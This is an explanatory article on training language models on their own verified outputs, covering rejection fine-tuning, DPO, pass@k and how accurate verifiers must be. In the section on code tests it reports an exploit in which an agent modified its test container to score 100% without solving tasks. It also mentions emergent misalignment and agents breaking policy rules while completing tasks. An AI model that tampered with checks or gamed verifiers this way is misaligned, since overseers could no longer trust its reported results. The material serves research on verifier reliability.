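# Training a language model on its own verified outputs, with weaker outputs as negatives

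## What the method is and the terms it uses

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To improve a model at a task, developers usually fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of good examples. For a long time, people had to write these examples by hand. In self-training on verified outputs, the model generates them instead. It attempts each training problem many times, an automatic check sorts the attempts, and further training makes those that passed more likely relative to worse ones. The method suits tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, such as arithmetic with a known result, programs with a test suite, or formal proofs.

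### One problem, one round

GSM8K is a public set of grade-school word problems, with about 7,500 for training. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver must find the total, which is 72. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran the whole loop on this dataset with Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta.

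The model first writes 30 solutions to each problem, each a series of reasoning steps ending in a number. Sampling at a moderately high temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token, makes the solutions vary. One solution might halve 48 to get 24, add that to 48, and reach 72. Another might stop at 24, the figure for May alone, and a third might double 48 instead of halving it and reach 144.

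A script then extracts the final number and compares it with 72. A *verifier* is any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects an output, such as this script, a test suite, a proof checker or a second model acting as judge. This script checks only the final number, so it will accept a solution in which two mistakes cancel out, which is called a *false acceptance*. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) calls these cases lucky guesses and warns that a model trained on them learns the faulty reasoning along with the right number.

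The *gate* is the rule that decides, from the verifier's verdicts, which outputs enter the training data. It can reject outputs that the verifier accepts. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), training on every accepted solution did worse than keeping only the first valid one for each problem, possibly because easy problems with many accepted solutions took up too much of the data. An output that passes the gate is a *positive*. A *negative* is the worse answer paired with it, and the prompt, positive and negative together make a *preference pair*. Here the solution ending in 72 could be the positive and the one ending in 144 the negative. Pang and colleagues drew 10 pairs per problem, which gave them 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

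A negative does not have to be an output that failed a check. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) scores samples with a verifier and pairs the highest-scored sample with the lowest-scored one, whatever their scores are. Other methods take the negative from a weaker model without checking it.

With a pass-or-fail verifier and a single model, a problem yields a pair only if the model sometimes gets it right and sometimes wrong. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, five samples will contain both a success and a failure about 23% of the time, and 30 samples about 79% of the time, which is one reason to take many samples. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains a model to judge actions in a graphical interface from before-and-after images, took five samples for each of 880 inputs and got 559 pairs, although it allowed two pairs per input. For problems the model never solved, Pang and colleagues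 added the human-written solution to the positives, so some of their positives were not the model's own outputs.

The last step, the update, trains the model on the pairs to produce a new model, which generates the next set of samples. One full cycle of sampling, checking and training is a *round*. Accuracy on GSM8K's separate test problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round and to 81.6% after four.

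### The two training losses

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers token by token, with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\,x)\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y an answer of T tokens, and θ the model's weights. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to each answer token, given the prompt and the preceding tokens.

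*Rejection fine-tuning* (RFT) applies the same loss to the model's own accepted outputs and discards the failures. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) write this as a weighted version of SFT, multiplying each answer's log-probability by its reward. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, this weighting filters out failed answers, so no term in the loss lowers their probability.

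*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does use the failures. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for pairs ranked by human labellers, but a verifier's verdict can supply the ranking just as well. Writing y⁺ for the positive and y⁻ for the negative, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

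π_θ is the model in training and π_ref the *reference model*, a frozen copy that usually starts out identical to it. The sigmoid σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each log-ratio measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began, and the loss falls as the positive's log-ratio pulls ahead of the negative's. Since only the gap counts, the loss can fall even while the positive itself becomes less likely, and many recipes add a supervised term on the positive for that reason.

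The formula comes from an older objective in reinforcement learning, which maximizes a reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and the reference (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). The best model under that objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and then rescales the results to sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the chance of preferring one answer to another is the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the extra term cancels, which gives the loss above without a separate reward model.

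β sets how tightly the reference holds the model, and a small example shows its effect. At the start both log-ratios are zero and the loss is about 0.69 whatever β is. Suppose training then moves the positive's log-ratio to +5 and the negative's to −5. With β at 0.1 the loss is still 0.31, and the pair goes on pulling at the weights. With β at 1 it is about 0.00005, and the pair has almost no further effect. A small β therefore lets the model travel further from where it began. Pang and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 1 and settled on 0.1 for GSM8K.

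### Measuring the result with pass@k

*Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and *pass@1* is the case of a single attempt. Simply drawing k answers per problem and counting gives a noisy figure. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number n of answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and average this quantity over the problems:

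$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, pass@5 is 0.78. Estimating pass@1 as 0.2 and computing 1 − 0.8⁵ gives 0.67, but Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased.

The code model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem, and 70.2% with 100. Self-training relies on roughly this difference, because the model could already produce many correct answers that it did not usually produce, and a verifier can pick them out. The *generation–verification gap* measures how much better outputs get when a verifier selects or reweights them. If none of the samples solves a problem, that problem provides no positive examples to train on.

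Published figures may not be directly comparable because papers use different sampling settings. Pang and colleagues score a single answer generated by choosing the most probable token at each step, while Chen and colleagues estimate pass@1 from random samples. The best temperature also depends on k. For one of the smaller Codex models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

### Three neighbouring methods

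*Distillation* trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The loss may be the same as when a model trains on its own answers, but the improvement comes partly from the teacher. In *Thomson* (2026), for example, a pool of open-weight models writes candidate answers and a judging model ranks them. The top answer becomes the positive, and the trainee's own answer can be the negative. Papers use these terms loosely. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025), for instance, uses "RFT" for training on samples from a teacher such as GPT-4, which would count as distillation under the definition above.

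In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.9% to 41.7% by training it on its own samples, and to 49.3% by training it on samples pooled from several models, some of them larger. Adding the other models' solutions accounted for more than half of the total gain. Pooling also more than doubled the number of distinct solutions per problem, so it's hard to tell how much of the extra gain came from stronger teachers and how much from variety.

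*Online reinforcement learning* also rewards a model for outputs that pass a check, but it keeps sampling from the latest version of the model during training. Self-training as described above samples once per round and then trains on that fixed set. The difference is one of degree, since self-training with very short rounds is close to online reinforcement learning. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) runs a controlled comparison of GRPO, a widely used online algorithm, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

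Finally, a model can train on its own outputs with no external check. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) describes methods that use only the model's own confidence as the reward. Some of them match training on verified rewards within the domain they trained on. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) improved on its base model by 5.2 points with no filtering, and by 10.2 points with two filters that need no outside answers. Its method gives the generated answer to a teacher copy of the model as a hint, instead of imitating the answer directly. When three quarters of the answers were wrong, the method still finished 3.3 points above the base model, while plain SFT on such data finished 4.4 points below it.

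Similarly, in *UniEvo-VL* (2026), which trains an image generator, one score rose from 13.45 to 37.94 without verification and to 39.37 with it. These figures come from a single run of each version, and even the unverified version excluded malformed corrections. Still, a gain after verified self-training is not enough to show that the verifier caused it. That requires a comparison with an otherwise identical run without the verifier.

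### Why the method is comparatively light

Sampling and training happen at separate times. A team can generate answers on one set of machines, check them, and inspect the data before training, usually for one or a few passes. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Pang and colleagues sampled on one machine with eight older graphics processors and trained on eight machines with eight newer ones each.

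DPO was meant to simplify reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate reward model and then has to sample from the language model throughout training. DPO needs only the probabilities that the model and its frozen reference assign to stored answers. As training proceeds, those answers look less and less like what the current model would write, but starting a new round replaces them with new samples.

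### History

The present form of the loop comes from *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). They prompted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, with a few worked examples, took one answer per question, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and fine-tuned on it. Each round restarted training from the original model to limit overfitting. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the right answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to that answer, and trained on the result as though there had been no hint. They called this step "rationalization". The full method reached only 10.7% accuracy on GSM8K, against 5.8% for fine-tuning on the answers alone. On a test of commonsense questions it reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

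Two papers from 2023 widened the sampling. Yuan and colleagues, who introduced the name RFT, drew 100 solutions per question, removed those with wrong answers or faulty calculations, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. Their gains disappeared at 33 billion parameters (54.5%, against 54.6% without the extra data), where 100 samples gave fewer than three distinct solutions per question, compared with about five for smaller models. Singh and colleagues, who called their method ReST-EM, left human-written solutions out of the training data, repeated the cycle, and moved to larger models and to code. They also justified the loop theoretically as a form of expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between reweighting samples and refitting a model to them. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the larger of two models gained 6.34 points and the smaller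 gained 5.94. Later rounds added little on MATH and reduced performance on code.

All of these methods discarded the failures. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) paired failures with successes and used DPO to train a separate verifier, which picked the best of many candidate answers at test time. This scored 4 to 17 percentage points higher than earlier methods, but the DPO-trained model soon got worse at writing solutions. Later that year, Pang and colleagues used such pairs to train the solution-writing model itself, adding a supervised term on the positive. Their model scored 73.1% after one round, compared with 65.2% for SFT on the positives alone.

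By 2026 the recipe was standard. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists repeated rejection sampling followed by SFT among the field's main patterns, along with self-play and self-verification with reinforcement learning or DPO. *Better, Faster* (2026) applies the same SFT and DPO recipes to large reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before they answer. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), whose models write reasoning that a logic solver can check, compared DPO with SFT at three model sizes. At 4 billion parameters, both versions solved the same 7,213 problems, DPO alone solved another 25, and SFT alone another 8. DPO improved consistency and the rate of verified correct answers at every size, so it mostly made the models more reliable and hardly helped them solve new problems. Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026),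 lists feedback quality among the main constraints on self-improvement loops.

### Two meanings of "misalignment"

The literature uses "misalignment" in two senses. The first is a mismatch between an output and the task or its specification, as when a program fails its tests or the total for Natalia's clips is wrongly given as 144. Rafailov and colleagues use this sense in the phrase "alignment with user intent". The second is harmful or deceptive conduct, such as an agent getting around a rule it was supposed to follow. This sense includes *emergent misalignment*, which is harmful behaviour across many topics after fine-tuning on bad examples from a narrow one.

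The same training loop can be used against either fault, depending on what the verifier checks. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with STaR, which keeps correct answers, and Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which keeps answers that follow written safety principles.

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) shows within one experiment that the two faults, failing a task and breaking a rule, can occur independently. It trains agents to comply with a policy, first by RFT and then by one pass of DPO, and records task success and policy violations separately. Because an agent can break a rule while completing its task, the negatives in the main recipe are runs that contain a forbidden action, cut off just after the turn in which it occurs. A verifier that checked only task completion would accept a successful run with a forbidden action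 as a positive.

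## Building the automatic check

A verifier checks one narrow property of an output, such as whether a program passes twelve tests or a number equals 72. Developers usually want something broader, such as a correct program or sound reasoning, and outputs that pass the check without meeting this broader goal get into the training data. The kinds of verifier below are listed roughly from most to least reliable, though a careful judging model can be better than a sloppy test suite.

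### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language in which people write theorems and proofs for a computer to check. A small core program, the kernel, checks every inference, so a proof that compiles establishes the theorem as stated. In slides on the language, de Moura (2025) writes that such proofs "eliminate guesswork". The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Lean's website describes a mathematical library, Tau Ceti, whose code AI contributors write and review while humans set the direction and the kernel checks the proofs. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. Running a second, independent checker guards against that, and in April 2026 Lean listed the launch of a public benchmark for such checkers.

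Writing a problem in Lean takes much more work than checking a proof, and the kernel can't detect a mistranslation. For example, a problem might ask for the largest number with some property, while the formal version only requires a proof that a certain number has the property. The formal statement compiles and can have a valid proof, but that proof doesn't show that the number is the largest.

*ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models translate a problem into a Lean statement that compiles but changes the problem's meaning. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American competition exam, one specialized translation model produced 21 statements that compiled, and one of them kept the problem's meaning. On 644 university-level competition problems, 62.1% of its statements compiled, and 9.3% both compiled and kept the meaning.

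ReForm adds a second check, on meaning. The model writes a formal statement, criticizes it against the original problem and revises it, all within one output. In training, the final statement earns a reward only if it compiles and a judging model finds it faithful, and each accurate criticism earns a separate reward. On the university-level problems, the 8-billion-parameter version produced faithful statements 57.3% of the time, compared with 40.8% for a model trained on the same data to translate in one pass. Without the reward for accurate criticism, ReForm's figure was 52.1%.

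The meaning check relies on a model's judgment, though. On 859 statements labelled by experts, the judge used in ReForm's training was right 79.1% of the time, and the best of seven judges was right 85.8% of the time. When human experts reviewed the 8-billion-parameter model's statements on two benchmarks, their totals were within four points of the automatic ones, so the judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections seem to have largely cancelled out. That is good enough for comparing models, but a gate is applied to one statement at a time, where errors don't cancel. Human-written statements aren't a safe substitute either. Chen and colleagues found errors of meaning in 16.4% of those in one standard benchmark and 38.5% in another.

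### Running code against tests

A test suite shows that a program behaved as expected on the inputs somebody thought to try. It requires someone to write the tests and a sandbox to run them in. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems found in the tests of SWE-bench, a set of real software issues for models to fix. When 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject a valid solution. A cleaned-up selection of 500 tasks followed, but a year later 26 of those turned out to have tests that accepted wrong fixes.

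Tests are also unreliable if the model can tamper with them. One exploit scored 100% on this selection and on two other benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the tests ran in a container that the agent could modify. An automatic check for self-training should therefore run its tests in an environment that the model's code cannot modify.

Zhang and colleagues audited six benchmarks by running the official checks on deliberately broken solutions. Even among the best checks, which were hand-written for each task, 36 out of 106 gave full marks to the reference solution with one block of changes removed. Another check, for a survival analysis, searched the submitted script for five text patterns, so it accepted a solution that replaced the survival times with random numbers.

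When an agent acts on a system, the check can compare the system's state before and after the agent runs. This is safer than reading the transcript, because an agent can claim to have cancelled a booking that is still active in the database. But on 24 of 146 customer-service tasks, the correct behaviour left the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing also passed.

### Matching a known answer

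Comparing a final answer with an answer key takes a few lines of code and almost no computing time, but keys contain mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, and found 16 whose official answer was wrong or physically impossible. On such questions, the check rejects correct solutions and can accept wrong ones.

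A bigger problem is solutions that reach the right answer by wrong steps, and estimates of how common they are depend on who does the checking. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judging model read three models' solutions to maths problems. It found unreliable reasoning in 20% to 40% of those with the right answer. They also report that many judging models object to trifles such as an unsimplified fraction. Yeadon and colleagues combined physicists' annotations with a debate between two AI models, and settled the disagreements by hand. They found an error in 24 of 154 solutions with the right answer (16%), counting any false claim, whether or not it affected the result. The subjects and models differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the higher estimates probably include a fair number of harmless slips.

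### Checking the steps as well

Verified Self-Improvement (VSI), a method from March 2026, tries to catch these lucky guesses with a script. When a solution's answer matches the key, the script extracts the arithmetic expressions and recomputes them with SymPy, a computer-algebra library. It also checks that intermediate results agree from step to step and that the solution meets constraints suited to word problems (for example, a number of clips can't be negative).

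In the earlier example, Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May. Suppose a model writes 48 ÷ 2 = 26 and then 48 + 26 = 72. Both equations are false, but the errors cancel, so a check of the final answer accepts the solution. VSI recomputes the equations and discards the solution because neither is correct, and it normally requires 80% of the expressions to be right.

The check still misses many errors. Under the 80% rule, a solution with ten equations can pass with a false one. A solution with no readable equations passes the arithmetic check by default, so the check does not catch mistakes written in words, such as "five times three is twenty". Recomputation also cannot detect a bad plan. If a solution multiplies 24 by 3 for the mistaken reason that there were three months, its arithmetic is still correct and its answer is 72.

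The experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, for five rounds on GSM8K. In the first round, VSI kept about 52% of all solutions, compared with 78% for the answer check alone, so it discarded about a third of the solutions with correct answers. With VSI, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 80.5% to 91.0%. With only the answer check it levelled off at 85.8%, and with no filter it fell to 73.2%. The unfiltered model's solutions also became much more alike over the five rounds, with their similarity score rising from 0.32 to 0.64, while the VSI model's score rose only from 0.30 to 0.35.

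The same models were also tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, although they had trained only on GSM8K. The starting model scored 45.5%. After five rounds, the unfiltered run scored 41.4%, the answer check 46.2%, majority voting 48.0%, and the reasoning checks 51.2%. Adding DPO, with pairs built from the same checks, gave 51.8%. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the order of runs with similar scores means little. The five-point lead of the reasoning checks over the answer check is more persuasive, especially because GSM8K shows a gap of the same size.

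It's less clear why the stricter check helped. Bad arithmetic disqualified only 9.1% of right-answer solutions in the VSI run, so many of the discards must have come from the other two checks. A manual audit of 100 discarded solutions found that a few per cent had been wrongly rejected. The gain may have come simply from keeping fewer solutions, since *Self-Verified Distillation* got better results by keeping fewer accepted solutions per problem. No run tested this by discarding a random third of the right-answer solutions. The checks take only about ten minutes of processor time per round, so they are worth using wherever a solution contains equations.

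### Agreement among samples

Without an answer key, an automatic check can keep the answer that most attempts agree on. This majority vote shows only that the attempts are consistent, so it accepts any mistake that most of them share. It also requires generating extra attempts.

The strongest evidence for voting comes from very small models. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained models with 14 million parameters on easy problems, had them answer slightly harder ones, and trained on those answers, round after round. For the vote, they trained several models from different random seeds rather than sampling one model repeatedly. When multiplying five-digit by six-digit numbers, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but answers shared by at least four of the five models were right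 93.3% of the time.

They then compared voting with an exact check on mazes, where the model had to write out the shortest path between two points. The mazes had no loops, so a path was easy to check. Each move had to follow a real connection, and the path had to end in the right place. Filtering the data by unanimous agreement among three models worked about as well as this check. Without a filter, self-training collapsed as the paths grew longer. Checking only the moves worked much better than checking only the endpoint, which fits the VSI result on steps and answers.

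Voting may help less with large language models. Few teams can afford to train five of them, and samples from a single model share its systematic errors, whereas models trained from different seeds make partly different mistakes. A cruder filter, based on length, also did well in the same experiments. Wrong answers to long additions tended to be too short, so Lee and colleagues discarded any output much shorter than the longest in its batch. Models trained on additions of up to 10 digits stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits with this filter, but broke down within ten rounds without it.

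### A separate judging model

Many tasks have neither tests nor an answer key, so a second model has to judge the output. A pass then means only that this model, with this prompt, detected no problem. Each verdict takes at least one model call and may not be repeatable. When Zhang and colleagues audited the judge of a 500-task benchmark for tool use, it changed its verdict on 72 tasks when given identical input twice, even with random sampling turned off. It rejected correct paraphrases of the reference answer on 47 tasks. Its prompt allowed numbers to be up to 5% off, but it failed values 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values 6% off on 40.

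Yeadon and colleagues asked eight judges whether physics solutions contained an error, with and without showing them an answer certified as correct. Seeing the answer raised the judges' balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. This measure is the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, and guessing scores 0.5. But the extra errors the judges caught were in solutions with wrong answers. Among solutions with a right answer and a faulty step, the share they flagged fell by 8 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance.

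A follow-up experiment with seven of the judges explains this result. When the researchers certified a faulty solution's wrong answer as correct, the share flagged fell by 66 percentage points compared with a truthful certificate. When they paired sound solutions with a false "correct" answer, flagging rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the new cases the judge claimed to find an error in the middle of the reasoning, which was sound. So a judge that has the answer key mostly compares final answers, which a script does for free. It makes more sense to match answers by script and have the judge read the steps without seeing the key.

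A smaller model can learn to judge solutions. Ding and colleagues trained one with 4 billion parameters to find flawed solutions among those with correct answers. It gained a point for a correct verdict and lost one for an incorrect verdict. When it correctly called a solution flawed, it also had to name the first wrong step, and it lost up to a point depending on how far off it was. This penalty reduced the expected score from guessing. The training labels came from the larger Qwen3-32B, so the small judge presumably learned some of that model's mistakes.

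### The model as its own judge

A model can check its own work without an answer key, tests or a second model, but the same error that leads it to write a wrong solution can also lead it to accept that solution. *Self-Verified Distillation* tries to reduce this risk by asking the model several different questions about each solution and repeating each question many times.

In the first stage, called cycle consistency, the model sees only the solution, guesses which question it answers, and then compares its guess with the real question. If a solution to the clips problem stopped at 24, the guess would be something like "How many clips did Natalia sell in May?", which doesn't match the real question. In the second stage, the model checks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors. In the third, it works out its own reference solution and accepts only a complete answer that is at least 95%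 correct. Each stage runs v times, and a single negative vote in any stage rejects the solution.

With v at 5, a solution needs 15 favourable votes. If the votes were independent and a good solution had a 98% chance of winning each one, it would pass all 15 about 74% of the time. A bad solution with a 50% chance on each vote would pass about once in 33,000 attempts. But the votes are far from independent because they all come from the same model, so a mistake that the model reliably misses will pass every time.

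The procedure requires many model calls. The first stage takes two calls, so each solution needs 4v in total. With eight solutions per question and v = 5, that makes 160 judging calls per question, or up to 8.5 million for the 53,125 maths questions in the study. These calls are needed only to build the training data. Using the same procedure at test time took up to 168 calls per problem, and the trained 4-billion-parameter model did slightly better with one call.

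Asking several different questions to check each solution worked better than asking one. With eight solutions per problem and v at 5, the full procedure improved Qwen3-4B by an average of 8.4 points across two maths tests, compared with 4.9 for a single plain question about correctness, also asked five times. However, the full procedure used four times as many calls, so some of its advantage may come from the number of votes rather than their variety.

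### Strictness against coverage

A stricter check accepts fewer bad outputs but also rejects more good ones. Some problems then have no positive example and can't form a preference pair, although some training losses can use failures alone. This affects hard problems most, because they have few correct solutions to begin with.

More sampling can make up for a gate that rejects some correct solutions. Suppose the model solves a problem 10% of the time. With one attempt, a gate that passes 74% of correct solutions yields a positive 7% of the time. With eight attempts, it yields at least one 46% of the time, not far below the 57% for a gate that never rejects a correct solution.

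*Self-Verified Distillation* varied the number of samples and the strictness together. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average gain over its starting point, in percentage points, on two held-out tests in each field.

| Solutions per question | Votes per stage (v) | Maths | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | none | +2.4 | +3.3 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | +3.2 | +3.7 | +1.6 |
| 1 | 3 | +3.6 | +3.8 | +4.1 |
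| 1 | 5 | +1.5 | +2.6 | +4.0 |
| 4 | 1 | +3.2 | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| 4 | 3 | +4.4 | +6.6 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 5 | +3.7 | +2.9 | +2.3 |
| 8 | 1 | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.4 |
| 8 | 3 | +4.1 | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| 8 | 5 | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |

Training on unfiltered data, from which only malformed outputs had been removed, made the model worse at code but better at maths and science. In maths, going from three votes to five reduced the gain with one or four solutions per question but doubled it with eight, which would make sense if the strictest filter needs many candidates. Most of the increase with eight solutions came from a single exam, AIME 2026. On four other maths tests, which were used to choose between checkpoints, the same setting gained 5.0 points on average against 3.8 for unfiltered data, a much smaller difference. In code, one solution per question with three votes did almost as well as the most demanding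 setting, with 12 judging calls per question instead of 160. A team with a limited budget could therefore reasonably start with few samples and moderate strictness.

How strict the check should be may also depend on how good the model already is. VSI has a fallback for early rounds, when a weak model produces few solutions that pass. If fewer than 500 pass, it lowers the required share of correct expressions from 80% to 50%. In online reinforcement learning runs, Ding and colleagues found that treating right answers with bad reasoning as failures slowed progress early on but led to clearly better results on AIME 2024 later.

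Their final method therefore gives a reward of 1 to a sound solution, 0 to a flawed solution with the right answer, and −1 to a wrong answer. The algorithm compares each attempt with the average for its problem. While most attempts are wrong, a flawed solution scores above the average, so training encourages it. Once right answers outnumber wrong ones, it tends to score below the average, so training discourages it. This tightens the standard without anyone having to decide when. A check that only accepts or rejects can't tighten its standard by itself, but a team could get a similar effect by adding checks on individual steps after the first round or two.

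### Testing the check before training

Zhang and colleagues found that official benchmark checks err mostly by accepting wrong work, while checks written by AI agents err mostly by rejecting correct work. On 33 command-line tasks, the checks generated by their own system rejected a do-nothing attempt 97% of the time but accepted the reference solution only 45% of the time. In self-training, checks like these would discard more than half of the correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tried them in training.

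Their audit procedure is easy to copy. For each task, it assembles a few attempts whose quality is already known:

- the reference solution, which must pass;
- an empty attempt, which must fail;
- near-misses, such as the reference with one step missing or one value changed, which must fail;
- harmless variants, such as the reference with an extra read-only query, which must pass.

Next, the auditor deletes one condition from the verifier and checks whether at least one of the known attempts now gets the wrong verdict. If none does, the set of attempts is too weak to test that condition. The auditor also runs everything three times to find unstable verdicts. Of 146 customer-service tasks, 89 had official checks that handled every known attempt correctly. Another 33 tasks had checks that accepted at least one near-miss, and these checks rejected, on average, only about half of the near-misses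 for a task.

A verifier that works on one kind of task can fail on another, so each new kind needs its own set of attempts already known to be good or bad. The set also gives a first estimate of how often the verifier accepts bad work and how often it rejects good work, which a team needs before deciding whether the verifier is accurate enough to use for training.

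## How accurate the check must be

An audit of this kind gives two error rates for a check. These rates and the model's own error rate determine what share of the accepted outputs is correct.

### The share of accepted data that is correct

Let p be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, φ (phi) the chance that the check passes a correct output, and ψ (psi) the chance that it passes a wrong one. Of all outputs, a share (1 − p)φ is correct and passes, and a share pψ is wrong and passes. The correct share of the accepted outputs, or *precision*, is therefore:

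$$\text{precision} = \frac{(1-p)\,\varphi}{(1-p)\,\varphi + p\,\psi}$$

If a check accepts 90% of correct outputs (φ = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (ψ = 0.3), and the model is wrong 60% of the time, then out of 100 outputs, 36 of the 40 correct ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones pass. Two thirds of the accepted data are correct. If the model is wrong 80% of the time, 18 correct and 24 wrong outputs pass, and precision drops to 43%.

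Passing the check multiplies the odds that an output is correct by φ/ψ, which is 3 here. A check that passes 30% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones gives the same precision but accepts a third as many outputs.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, collects error rates for real checks. The table puts three of them into the formula, below the invented example.

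| Check | φ | ψ | Precision if 40% of outputs are wrong | Precision if 80% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.90 | 0.30 | 82% | 43% |
| Rule-based answer matching, MATH-500 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Language model as judge, MATH-500 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 79% | 38% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model | 0.61 | 0.02 | 98% | 88% |

The reward model rejects 39% of correct answers, but it would still give much cleaner training data than the judge. Its low ψ may be higher on real mistakes, because the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted and perhaps easier to spot.

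The check's error rates also change with the model that generates the outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier, working without reference answers, whose ψ rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the generator got stronger. Suppose φ is 0.9 for both generators, and the weaker one is wrong 60% of the time and the stronger one 30%. The check then raises the correct share from 40% to 65% for the weaker generator, but only from 70% to 72% for the stronger one. The same verifier rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest, so an average φ is a poor guide to hard problems. Measuring precision directly in each round, by grading a random sample of accepted outputs, is safer. A sample of 200 gives a standard error of about three points when precision is about two thirds.

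Asking a noisy verifier several times can improve the ratio of its pass rate on correct answers to its pass rate on incorrect ones. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), an answer becomes a positive if a large enough share of its verdicts are favourable, becomes a negative if a large enough share are unfavourable, and is otherwise discarded. Raising the threshold made the verdicts more accurate. If verdicts were independent, requiring two passes out of two would change pass rates of 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.81 and 0.09, raising the ratio from 3 to 9. The real improvement is smaller because repeated verdicts from one model share errors.

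### The breakdown point

*Model collapse* is the decline in performance that can follow when models train on model-generated data. For example, in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, the unfiltered run's accuracy on MATH-500 rose slightly in the first round and then fell in every later one. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) worked out how accurate a check must be to prevent this decline.

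Their theorem concerns a much simpler learner than a language model. Each example is a point in a space with many dimensions, with one of two equally common labels, and the points of each label form a bell-shaped cloud. A generator labels the points and gets a share p of them wrong. The check keeps correctly labelled points with probability φ and wrongly labelled ones with probability ψ. These rates are the same for both labels, and the check decides on each point independently. Logistic regression, a linear model that separates two classes with a flat boundary, then trains on the kept points alone. As the amount of data grows without limit, the outcome depends on whether p is above or below the *breakdown point*:

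$$p^* = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\varphi}$$

If p is below p\*, the trained model agrees with the best possible classifier everywhere. Above p\*, it learns the two labels the wrong way round and disagrees everywhere.

At the breakdown point, precision is one half, meaning half the accepted labels are wrong. This happens when (1 − p)φ = pψ, and solving for p gives the formula above. The proof relies on the same comparison, because training succeeds when correct labels outnumber wrong ones among the accepted points. With only two labels, every wrong label is the opposite of the right one, so all the wrong labels push the boundary towards the same reversed rule. With unlimited data, random variation averages out, and the larger group determines the result.

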